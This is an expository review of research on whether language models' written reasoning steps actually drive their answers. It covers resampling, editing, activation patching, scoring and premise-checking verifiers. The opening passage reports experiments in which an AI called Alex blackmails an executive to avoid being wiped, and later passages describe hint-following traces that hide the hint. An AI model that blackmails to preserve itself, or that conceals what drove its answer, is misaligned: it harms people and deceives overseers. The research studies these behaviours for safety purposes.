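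They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company is about to wipe an AI system called Alex. Alex can read the company's emails, which reveal that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", barely changed the outcome, even though they look like an obvious motive. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which for an even choice between two outcomes would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing plans had more effect. The simpler measure, which ignores content that comes back, had shown fairly similar effects for all types of sentence.

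Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalisations, but they describe this as a null finding and not as proof that self-preservation is irrelevant. Their caution is justified because removing a sentence about survival from the trace leaves the prompt unchanged. The prompt describes the coming wipe and includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The motive could therefore still have mattered even though stating it had little effect.

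They also tested whether an experimenter could write the replacement. They inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or ethical concern, either handwritten or taken from other traces. For comparison, they resampled the model's next sentence many times at the same point and chose versions with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences had small and inconsistent effects on blackmail and whistleblowing, while the resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

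A model has no record of who wrote the text it is continuing, so the difference must come from the wording. A stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" may not fit what came before, and the model often continues as if it weren't there. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it. Resampled sentences may work better partly because they say something more specific, even if they score as equivalent in meaning to the stock phrases.

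The advantage is less clear in mathematics. The table shows how often the model continued its previous line of reasoning after each kind of sentence.

| Source of the new sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Another trace from the same model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

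In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. So resampling is the safer choice for studying decisions, but these results don't justify dismissing experiments that edit a calculation by hand.

Another of their experiments studied influence that is spread across several sentences. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it, repeating this with longer and longer portions of the trace. This resembles activation patching, which copies a model's internal states from one run into another.

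The more of the trace researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so part of the hint's influence was that the model raised fewer doubts. Testing such a trace one sentence at a time could make each sentence look unimportant, even though together they changed the answer.

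## Changing a stated step and watching what follows

Deleting a sentence can change what a model writes next even when the sentence has no substance, as happened with "Okay, let's see". To test whether a model used a step's content, an experimenter can change that content and predict the result. In the museum example, changing the total to £70 should have led to an answer of £63. An answer of £58 would show only that the edit had affected the model's output.

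A step is *load-bearing* if changing its content changes the outcome in the way that would follow from the new content. It is *decorative* if it looks useful but has almost no measured effect on the answer. Estimates of how common each kind is vary widely, largely because researchers change different things and measure the effect in different places.

### The 2023 tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced methods that many later experiments borrow. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

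In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake clearly affected the answer, but because 6% was unavailable, a researcher who saw only the final choice could not tell whether the assistant had used the new figure or the mistake had just disrupted its reasoning.

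How much the assistant relied on its reasoning depended on the task. Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Reliance had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

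In a further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning in another test barely changed accuracy, which ruled out a code hidden in the exact wording as the source of the benefit.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models need reasoning less because they can often answer without it. They also acknowledge that they could not say how much weight each test deserved, because they had no independent way of knowing how the model actually reached its answers. Later researchers have partly solved this problem by using tasks in which they know the correct links between steps, or exactly what a changed step should lead to.

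### Renaming a premise in a logic puzzle

In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 logic puzzles with known proofs from the ProntoQA benchmark. The puzzles chain together invented categories. For example, "Stella is a bonkus" and "Bonkuses are bunkuses" imply that Stella is a bunkus. After the model solved each puzzle in writing, Nakamura renamed one category, ran the model again and checked which of its conclusions had changed.

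To test the rule "Bonkuses are bunkuses", for instance, the experimenter replaces "bunkus" with "zqbunkus" in every premise. If the model now concludes that Stella is a zqbunkus, the experimenter counts that step as depending on the rule.

The links found this way matched the proofs with an F1 of 0.806. About 79% of the reported links were real, and the test found 82% of the real ones. The main comparison method, which runs the model five times and checks whether its steps agree, scored 0.343. Agreement can show that a step is stable but not which premises it needs, so this method links each stable step to every premise in the puzzle. Simply comparing the text before and after renaming scored 0.787, so most of the improvement came from changing a premise and very little from parsing the conclusions more carefully.

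The paper also reports "right answer, wrong reasoning" in 66% of the puzzles that GPT-4o solved. This is no evidence of bad reasoning. In 33 of the 50 puzzles, at least one step stayed the same when Nakamura renamed a category in a premise that the proof requires. In all 33, that premise was the one that introduces the individual, such as "Stella is a bonkus". Here is what renaming does to such a puzzle:

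| | Original | With "bonkus" renamed |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Stella is a bonkus | Stella is a zqbonkus |
| Second premise | Bonkuses are bunkuses | Zqbonkuses are bunkuses |
| Correct conclusion | Stella is a bunkus | Stella is a bunkus |

The conclusion should stay the same, because it still follows from the premises. A perfect logician who used both premises would therefore get a "wrong reasoning" verdict on every puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote very regular proofs, got that verdict on 49 of 50. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-4o a rate of 28%. Correcting two bugs raised it to 66% and removed the only two cases that involved any other kind of premise. Nakamura acknowledges this limitation but keeps the "wrong reasoning" label.

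A second version of the test renames the category in one premise only. "Stella is a zqbonkus" then no longer connects with "Bonkuses are bunkuses", so a model that relies on the first premise should stop concluding that Stella is a bunkus. This version did detect the dependence in the Stella puzzle, which the paper presents as an example of a step that misstates its basis. However, breaking the chain also changes every later step. On its own, this version found 90% of the real links, but only 60% of the links it reported were real.

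Once "bunkus" is gone from the puzzle, any model that solves the new version will write "zqbunkus" at the right step, even if it worked out the whole chain before it began writing. The test found all 150 links of this kind, which mainly shows that GPT-4o could solve the renamed puzzles. Also, because the experimenter changes the question, the result shows which premises in the question affect a step but is little evidence of whether one written step depends on another.

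### Swapping a step inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested written steps directly with activation patching. They copied between runs the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer produces for each token.

Their questions require between two and six lookups, or *hops*, among invented names. Suppose the question gives these facts (the names here are made up for illustration):

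- The teacher of Dovit is Marn.
- The neighbour of Marn is Pelk.
- The neighbour of Tasso is Rimmo.

An experimenter asks a model, "Who is the neighbour of Dovit's teacher?" The model writes "Step 1: Marn", then "Step 2: Pelk", and answers Pelk. The experimenter tests step 1 as follows.

1. She changes the first fact so that Dovit's teacher is Tasso, runs the model, and saves its activations at the point where it writes "Tasso".
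2. She goes back to the original question and has the model process its own trace up to "Marn", but replaces the activations there with the saved ones.
3. She lets the model continue. If it answers Rimmo, step 1 was load-bearing.

The visible text still contains "Marn", so the switch to Rimmo must come from the patched activations. If the patch had only disrupted the model's computation, the model would be unlikely to produce Rimmo.

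In Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, 76.9% of patches produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the same activations at a random position. With the original patches, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% across chain lengths. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. So the smaller model seems to rely less on its written steps as the chains get longer. But only 120 of its 250 runs had a correct answer in the required format, and the six-hop figure probably rests on very few of them.

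The paper also claims that the larger model's written steps carry about 96% of the effect that patching could achieve. It bases this on another experiment, in which patching the fact in the question changed the answer as predicted 83% of the time. But 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%, and even the best layer, at 78.3%, gives only 94%. The 83% figure is also not the most that patching could achieve, because a simpler intervention exceeded it.

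That simpler intervention was to edit the trace, replacing "Marn" with "Tasso", and let the model continue. This produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When only one of the two methods produced the predicted answer for a step, it was editing in 111 cases and the other method in 14. The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points at two hops and 6.6 at six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their steps, partly because the model may just be rereading the edited trace. This objection is strange, since reading "Tasso" and continuing from it is a way of using the step. Patching could equally understate that use, because the layers below the patch have already processed "Marn" and later tokens can still take in information from those layers. Patching also works less cleanly when the two names have different numbers of tokens, because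 the saved activations don't fit the positions they replace. The 11-point gap is therefore a difference between two imperfect measures, and it isn't clear which is closer to the truth.

### Scoring steps in real mathematics

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised the *True-Thinking Score*, a measure for reasoning traces in ordinary mathematics. A 2026 revision of the paper applies the score to newer and larger models.

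Let $s$ be the step to test, $C$ the steps before it, and $y^*$ the answer that the model gives after its full trace. The experimenter makes altered versions, $s'$ and $C'$, by shifting the numbers in them by up to 3 in either direction. (If the step has no numbers, she deletes it.) After each combination, she adds "The final result is" and reads off the probability that the model gives to $y^*$. The score is

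$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is intact, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier reasoning is wrong.

Suppose the museum trace ends with a check, "Five times £12 is £60, and 10% off makes £54." With the earlier steps intact, the model gives £54 a probability of 0.99 when the check is correct and 0.97 when its numbers are wrong, a difference of 0.02. With the earlier steps corrupted, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.21. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have made the check look nearly useless, even though it could correct for a mistake in those steps.

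Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average shift of half a percentage point. In one example, a model simplifies an expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Corrupting the check changed the probability of the answer by $6.4\times10^{-12}$ with the earlier steps intact and by $4.5\times10^{-14}$ with them corrupted, which gives a score of about $3.2\times10^{-12}$.

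On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this definition. The figure was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not in strict order of size. Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks like the one above. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed within the same trace.

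Two further experiments suggest that the score is valid. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also calculated the average difference between a model's activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When they added this difference at a corrupted step that a 7-billion-parameter model had been ignoring, the model went wrong in 55.0% of cases on one set of problems, compared with 4.0% when they added a random vector of the same size. This suggests that the model's internal activity reflects whether it is using a step.

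Pruning steps from a finished trace shows only that the model can reach the answer from the steps that remain. The model may have needed the pruned steps to write the remaining ones.

### Why the estimates differ

The three experiments change different things and measure the effect at different points.

| Experiment | What changes | Where the effect is measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | A category in the question | Each step's conclusion | F1 of 0.806 against known proofs |
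| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Activations at a written step | The answer, after the model finishes its trace | 76.9% load-bearing in Qwen3-4B |
| Zhao and colleagues | Numbers in a written step | The probability of the answer, immediately after the step | Over 30% decorative in Kimi-K2.6 |

The results differ partly because some tasks force a model to depend on its steps. In a lookup chain, the model has to find one name before it can look up the next, and a small model probably can't follow six hops without writing them down. Each name also tends to appear just once in the trace. On a competition problem, a strong model may see the answer early, calculate it in two ways, or state a result several times, in which case no single step is essential.

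This may also explain why model size seems to have opposite effects. In the 2023 tests, larger models could often answer the questions without reasoning, and they relied on their reasoning less. In the lookup chains, where reasoning was hard to avoid, the larger of two models relied on its steps more. These results are compatible, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

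Redundancy can make every step look unnecessary even when the model needs the reasoning as a whole. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of school mathematics problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but its individual steps are interchangeable.

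The same model also recovered its answer from a single sentence of its reasoning 90.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its direct accuracy of 2%. A model would produce both figures if it solved the problem again whenever it had a sentence to start from. In that case, the deletions would reveal little about which steps it used the first time.

The True-Thinking Score partly accounts for redundancy, because its second half corrupts the earlier copies of a result. But a strong model can often recompute the result from the question, which the score leaves intact.

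Timing also matters, because Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing. If the model has to answer after the first lookup in a chain of six, it will probably give the correct name a low probability whether or not the lookup is right. The score would then be close to zero, although the whole chain depends on that step. Patching would correctly show this dependence, because the model writes the other five lookups before it answers. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, as this would predict. Some of their "decorative" steps may therefore be early steps that affect the answer through what the model writes next, like the plans that mattered in resampling but not when the model had to answer at once.

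Conversely, a step can affect the next one but not the final answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, add three-digit numbers in stages. They changed a digit in one stage, such as turning "511 + 30 =" into "611 + 30 =", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across the stages, its next result matched the edit 39.3% of the time. They then let the model finish freely and labelled 60 of these continuations by hand. Only 3.3% carried the error through to the final answer. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it.

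When a model reaches the right answer despite an altered step, it may have corrected the error rather than ignored the step, and the final answer alone doesn't show which. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports such corrections in nine reasoning models. The models usually reached the right answer even after edits that added false facts or faulty reasoning. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" often marked the start of a correction. Edits near the beginning of a trace did more harm than later ones, and larger models recovered more reliably.

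### When the model settles on an answer

Many steps might not affect the answer because it is already fixed by the time the model writes them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

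On average, Google's gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its trace, depending on the set of problems, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Both then kept writing, often with expressions of doubt and further checks, while the answer stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues also shifted some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had all of its correct earlier working in the second case but only the corrupted part in the first. Changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that part of its trace.

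In some cases, reasoning never changes the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced answers in much the same way and found that Qwen3-4B's preferred answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The rate varied widely by task. The answer stayed the same on about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it almost never changed when the model had to pick a software tool. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, left out every problem that the model could already solve without reasoning, so their boundaries describe only cases where reasoning helped.

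An answer can stay the same even when the later steps really check it, because a check that finds no error leaves the answer alone. To tell a real check from an empty one, researchers have to see what happens when the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier working, left a correct check in place, and found cases in which the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. That is better evidence than a stable answer that the later steps had no effect. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against calling the later steps useless, since a forced answer can't reveal every use they might have.

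*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that models commit to an answer early. The researchers gave nine open-weight models small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained probes to read the values of A and B from the models' internal activity. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing out its steps, the best probes identified B about half the time and A only 18% of the time. As it wrote, accuracy for both rose to at least 97%. The model was therefore calculating each value as it wrote and had not worked out the final answer beforehand.

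Kudo and colleagues supported this with patching. Copying activations from another puzzle into the written working could make the model give that puzzle's answer, while copying them into the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent statement of the value it needed in the written working, which may be why deleting the first copy of a repeated premise made no difference in the sheep problem. The models also seemed not to calculate values they didn't need. When a puzzle included an irrelevant third variable, the probes identified its value at most 44% of the time.

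The two findings are compatible. In these puzzles, the model has to calculate B before A, and its working stops as soon as it reaches the answer. The reasoning models in the other experiments keep going after they reach an answer. A trace could well begin with steps that the answer depends on and end with checks that have no effect on it. The puzzles also follow a fixed format that the models copy from examples, so they are weak evidence about how a model works through a long, untidy problem.

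### Whether an edited trace is a fair test

All of these interventions put the model in a situation it didn't create. Scalena and colleagues therefore prefer cutting a trace short to editing it, since the result of an edit depends on how the model interprets the edited text. But cutting a trace short and forcing an answer is also an intervention, because the model might otherwise have kept reasoning.

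Kang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that editing a step changes how the model uses it. They focused on one stage of the addition, where the model followed the edited number only 21.1% of the time. They suspected that it was detecting the error and directing its attention elsewhere. To test this, they recorded its attention patterns on other, unedited sums and imposed them on the edited ones. The model then followed the edited number 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns taken from edited sums, the rate was only 14.7%, so the increase did not come just from fixing the attention patterns.

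This suggests that the model normally relies on that stage and stops relying on it when the number looks wrong. An ordinary editing test would have classed the stage as mostly unused. The evidence comes from one model doing simple sums, and most of the other stages showed a weaker effect. Forcing an attention pattern is also an artificial intervention. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the model ignored a step just because changing it left the answer the same.

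It also casts doubt on Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's advice to treat editing scores as upper bounds. In their lookup chains, editing the text had more effect than patching. Kang and colleagues found the opposite in the addition task, where patching the middle layers changed the result more often than editing the text. The difference may depend on how easily the model can detect the change. It can easily detect that 111 + 400 is not 611, but it would have to look up Dovit's teacher again to detect that "Tasso" is wrong. If so, editing will tend to understate a model's reliance on the steps it can check most easily.

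## Checking each step against only the premises it needs

An overseer who only wants to know whether a model's argument is right can check the text, without editing the trace and rerunning the model. But most of the earlier sentences in a long trace are irrelevant to any given step, and they can distract a model that is checking it.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) check each step in two stages. A model first identifies the earlier steps that the step relies on, then judges the step given only those earlier steps. They call a chain with these links added a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

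### Finding the premises

They tried two ways of finding premises. In the first, the model is given the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it checks one earlier step at a time and answers yes or no to whether that step is a premise. For a 50-step chain, the first way takes about 50 queries and the second takes 1,225, one for each pair of steps.

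Checking for premises pair by pair takes more compute than listing them together and is less accurate overall. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises pair by pair and 94% when it listed them together. But only 75% of the steps it named pair by pair were real premises, compared with 89% of those it listed together. On incorrect solutions, the pair-by-pair method was worse on both measures.

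Mukherjee and colleagues found that the pairwise method often picks up indirect dependencies. In the museum trace, the ticket price is a premise for the £60, and the £60 is a premise for the final £54. A model asked whether the price matters to the £54 could reasonably answer yes, because the question doesn't prompt it to check whether the £60 already accounts for the price.

### One mistake and two kinds of error

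Once it has a step's premises, the model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, then checks whether the step is consistent with those premises. A program then follows the links between steps and their premises to find steps that passed both checks but depend on a wrong premise.

Suppose the museum group also wants two lockers at £2 each. The correct total is now £58, but a model writes this:

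| Step | Text | Premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five tickets at £12 come to £50. | The question | Native error |
| 2 | The discount is 10% of £50, which is £5. | The question, 1 | Accumulation error |
| 3 | Two lockers cost £4. | The question | Correct |
| 4 | The total is £50 − £5 + £4 = £49. | 1, 2, 3 | Accumulation error |

The arithmetic check catches step 1. If the step had said only "The tickets come to £50", there would be no sum to check, and the second check would have to catch the error. Steps 2 and 4 are wrong only because they use the £50, and they pass both checks because 10% of £50 is £5 and the arithmetic in the final sum is correct.

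If the checker had only one "wrong" label and applied it to step 2, the overseer would look for a fault in that step's calculation, which has none. If the checker called step 2 correct, she would accept a £5 discount that should be £6. With two labels, she knows to fix step 1 and then recalculate steps 2 and 4. A step with an accumulation error can still be true, because two mistakes sometimes cancel out, but the chain doesn't justify believing it.

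### How much the premises help

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 607 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for problems from four mathematics collections. 203 solutions reached the right answer and 214 reached a wrong one. The other 190 were originally correct, but GPT-4o had inserted an error into each and adjusted the later steps to match. Accumulation errors, found in 741 steps, were nearly as common as native errors, found in 764.

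The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five. The scores below therefore mostly measure agreement with a stronger model.

The larger models recovered most of the premises. "Found" is the share of reference premises the model named, and "real" is the share of steps it named that were reference premises.

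| Model | GSM8K: found | GSM8K: real | MATH: found | MATH: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 81.3% | 96.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5% | 67.4% | 59.7% | 55.9% |

GPT-4o's F1 on GSM8K was about 0.90, much higher than the 0.646 of ReasoningFlow's labeller. But GSM8K solutions average only six or seven steps, so there are few wrong steps to choose. This result doesn't justify expecting 90% recall on a trace of several hundred steps.

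Mukherjee and colleagues consider finding every premise more important than avoiding extra ones, because an extra premise doesn't stop anyone from checking the step. But extra premises can do harm when the program traces errors. If the model wrongly listed step 1 as a premise for the lockers, step 3 would inherit an unrelated error. Even for the better models, about 30% of the premises they named on MATH were not in the reference set, so this could happen often.

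Models usually judged a step more accurately when they saw only its premises than when they saw the whole chain. Accuracy rose in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set, typically by about 10 percentage points. The exception was the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy on MATH fell by 5 points. The next table shows how often two of the models gave the right label on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

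| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The biggest improvement was on accumulation errors, but some of it comes from how the labels were assigned. The judge that saw the whole chain had to choose the accumulation label itself, whereas in the other condition a program assigned it by following the links. A fairer test would have run the same program on the first judge's verdicts.

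Seeing less of the chain also led to more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. Most of Llama's false alarms must have a cause other than missed premises. Missing a premise makes a sound step look unsupported, but Llama's accuracy was only 78.1% even when it had the reference premises. On chains this short, the models seem to have more trouble judging steps than finding their premises.

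Inserted errors were much easier to find than natural ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors and 65.2% in solutions that were wrong to begin with. Tests that rely on inserted errors therefore probably overstate the checker's accuracy.

These checkers date from 2024, but small recent models still often miss errors. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a benchmark of flawed solutions. The models identified the first wrong step only 58% to 66% of the time, and telling them the correct final answer made no consistent difference.

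### Where the idea came from

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 number the facts in the question and begin each step with its own number and those of the statements it used, such as "#4 (by #1 #2)". A second query then checked the step against the cited statements.

When GPT-3.5 checked whole chains, half of them valid and half flawed, it was right 52% of the time. It approved nearly every chain, including 93% of the flawed ones. Checking each step against only the premises it cited raised accuracy to 69%. With every earlier statement included, step-by-step checking was 57% accurate. Only the context differed between the two step-by-step conditions, so this is cleaner evidence than PARC's that hiding irrelevant statements helps. Restricting the context made no difference on a task that joins the last letters of several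 words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

A model can cite the wrong premises for a correct step. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.46 inches but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, although the step follows from the two facts and only the citation is wrong. PARC identifies the premises itself, which avoids this problem and lets it handle ordinary traces without citations.

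*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* introduces a stricter rule. You, Xue and colleagues (2025) judge each claim using only the earlier claims that have already passed. In the museum example, the £50 fails and drops out, so step 2 no longer has a source for it and fails too. If the judge gives a claim an 80% chance of following from what came before, the method keeps it in about 80% of repeated runs. A later claim's score is its average over all the runs,

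$$\hat\tau_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{E}\big(C^{(i)},c_k\big)$$

where $C^{(i)}$ is the set of earlier claims kept in run $i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the judge's probability that they support claim $c_k$.

The method comes with a guarantee. For a chain with $m$ derived claims, every score will be within $\varepsilon$ of its true average with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

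For 50 claims, it takes about 380 runs, or up to 19,000 judgements, to be 95% sure that every score is within 0.1. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the judge is wrong about what follows from what, more runs won't correct the score.

On very long artificial chains, where an early error can affect many later steps, the method reached an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points higher than the alternatives. On a benchmark of more ordinary mathematical solutions, it did no better than a judge that read the whole chain (0.640 against 0.643 with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.636 against 0.675 with Qwen3-4B).

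### Translating the steps into logic

In all the methods above, a language model decides whether a step follows. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver called Z3, which can test whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To check a step, Z3 tests the statements accepted so far together with the step's negation. If they can't all be true, the step follows from the accepted statements.

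A language model first translates the step into a formula. The solver then has three possible findings:

- The step follows, and VeriCoT accepts it.
- The accepted statements rule the step out, and VeriCoT reports a *contradiction*.
- Neither is the case. The language model then proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.

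VeriCoT marks steps that the model can't translate as *untranslatable*.

In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this because it has no rule connecting birth years to ages. The model supplies the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. This gives 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the step passes.

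If the step had said "at most 15", VeriCoT's solver would have found it ungrounded. Feng and colleagues make a small mistake when they write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. The rule sets only an upper limit, so an age of 12 would satisfy both formulas.

They tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

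| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On the logic puzzles, passing was clearly associated with a correct final answer. Only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 tax chains passed, so the smaller gaps in those rows could be due to chance. The table covers only final answers, so it doesn't show how often VeriCoT judged individual steps correctly.

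The solver checks only the formulas, so mistakes in translating the argument into them can go undetected. In the Charlie example, the conclusion "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023" becomes $\mathit{Qualifies}(\mathit{charlie})$, which omits the year. If the conclusion had been that he would qualify in 2030, when he will be 25, and the translation had again omitted the year, the false conclusion would have passed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about the formulas can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the supplied premises are correct.

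A good argument can also fail VeriCoT's check because of a sentence its conclusion doesn't depend on. One tax chain failed because it included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't translate because it expresses only a possibility. One logic chain failed because of an unsupported aside about which animals eat each other.

### Premises that the checker supplies

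When Feng and colleagues stopped VeriCoT from supplying premises, the share of chains that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Almost every pass therefore depends on premises the checker added. Depending on the dataset, model judges rated 84% to 93% of the added common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary for the step.

A checker looking for a missing premise already has the conclusion, which makes it more likely to supply a premise that justifies the step. Suppose the museum trace says, "Five people are going, so they get 10% off." This follows if five people count as a group. A model asked to fill the gap will probably supply that premise, as a cooperative reader would. If the museum's minimum group size is ten, the discount is wrong, and the model that wrote the trace may not have taken the minimum into account at all.

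In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) have a model list the facts, assumptions and constraints in the question before they show it the trace, to keep it from inventing premises to rescue a step. A second model then translates the trace into a small formal language, so that a program can run the calculations while a language model audits whatever can't be formalised. However, some reasonable assumptions only come to mind when one reads the step that needs them. If the first model leaves one out, a sound step may look unsupported.

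### Whether seeing the links helps people find errors

ReasonDiag, an interactive tool from March 2026, shows the person checking a trace which premises each step relies on. It uses PARC's method to find all of a step's premises at once, then checks facts by web search and logic with the Z3 solver (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026, *When the Chain Breaks*). It marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs from them to the later steps that depend on them.

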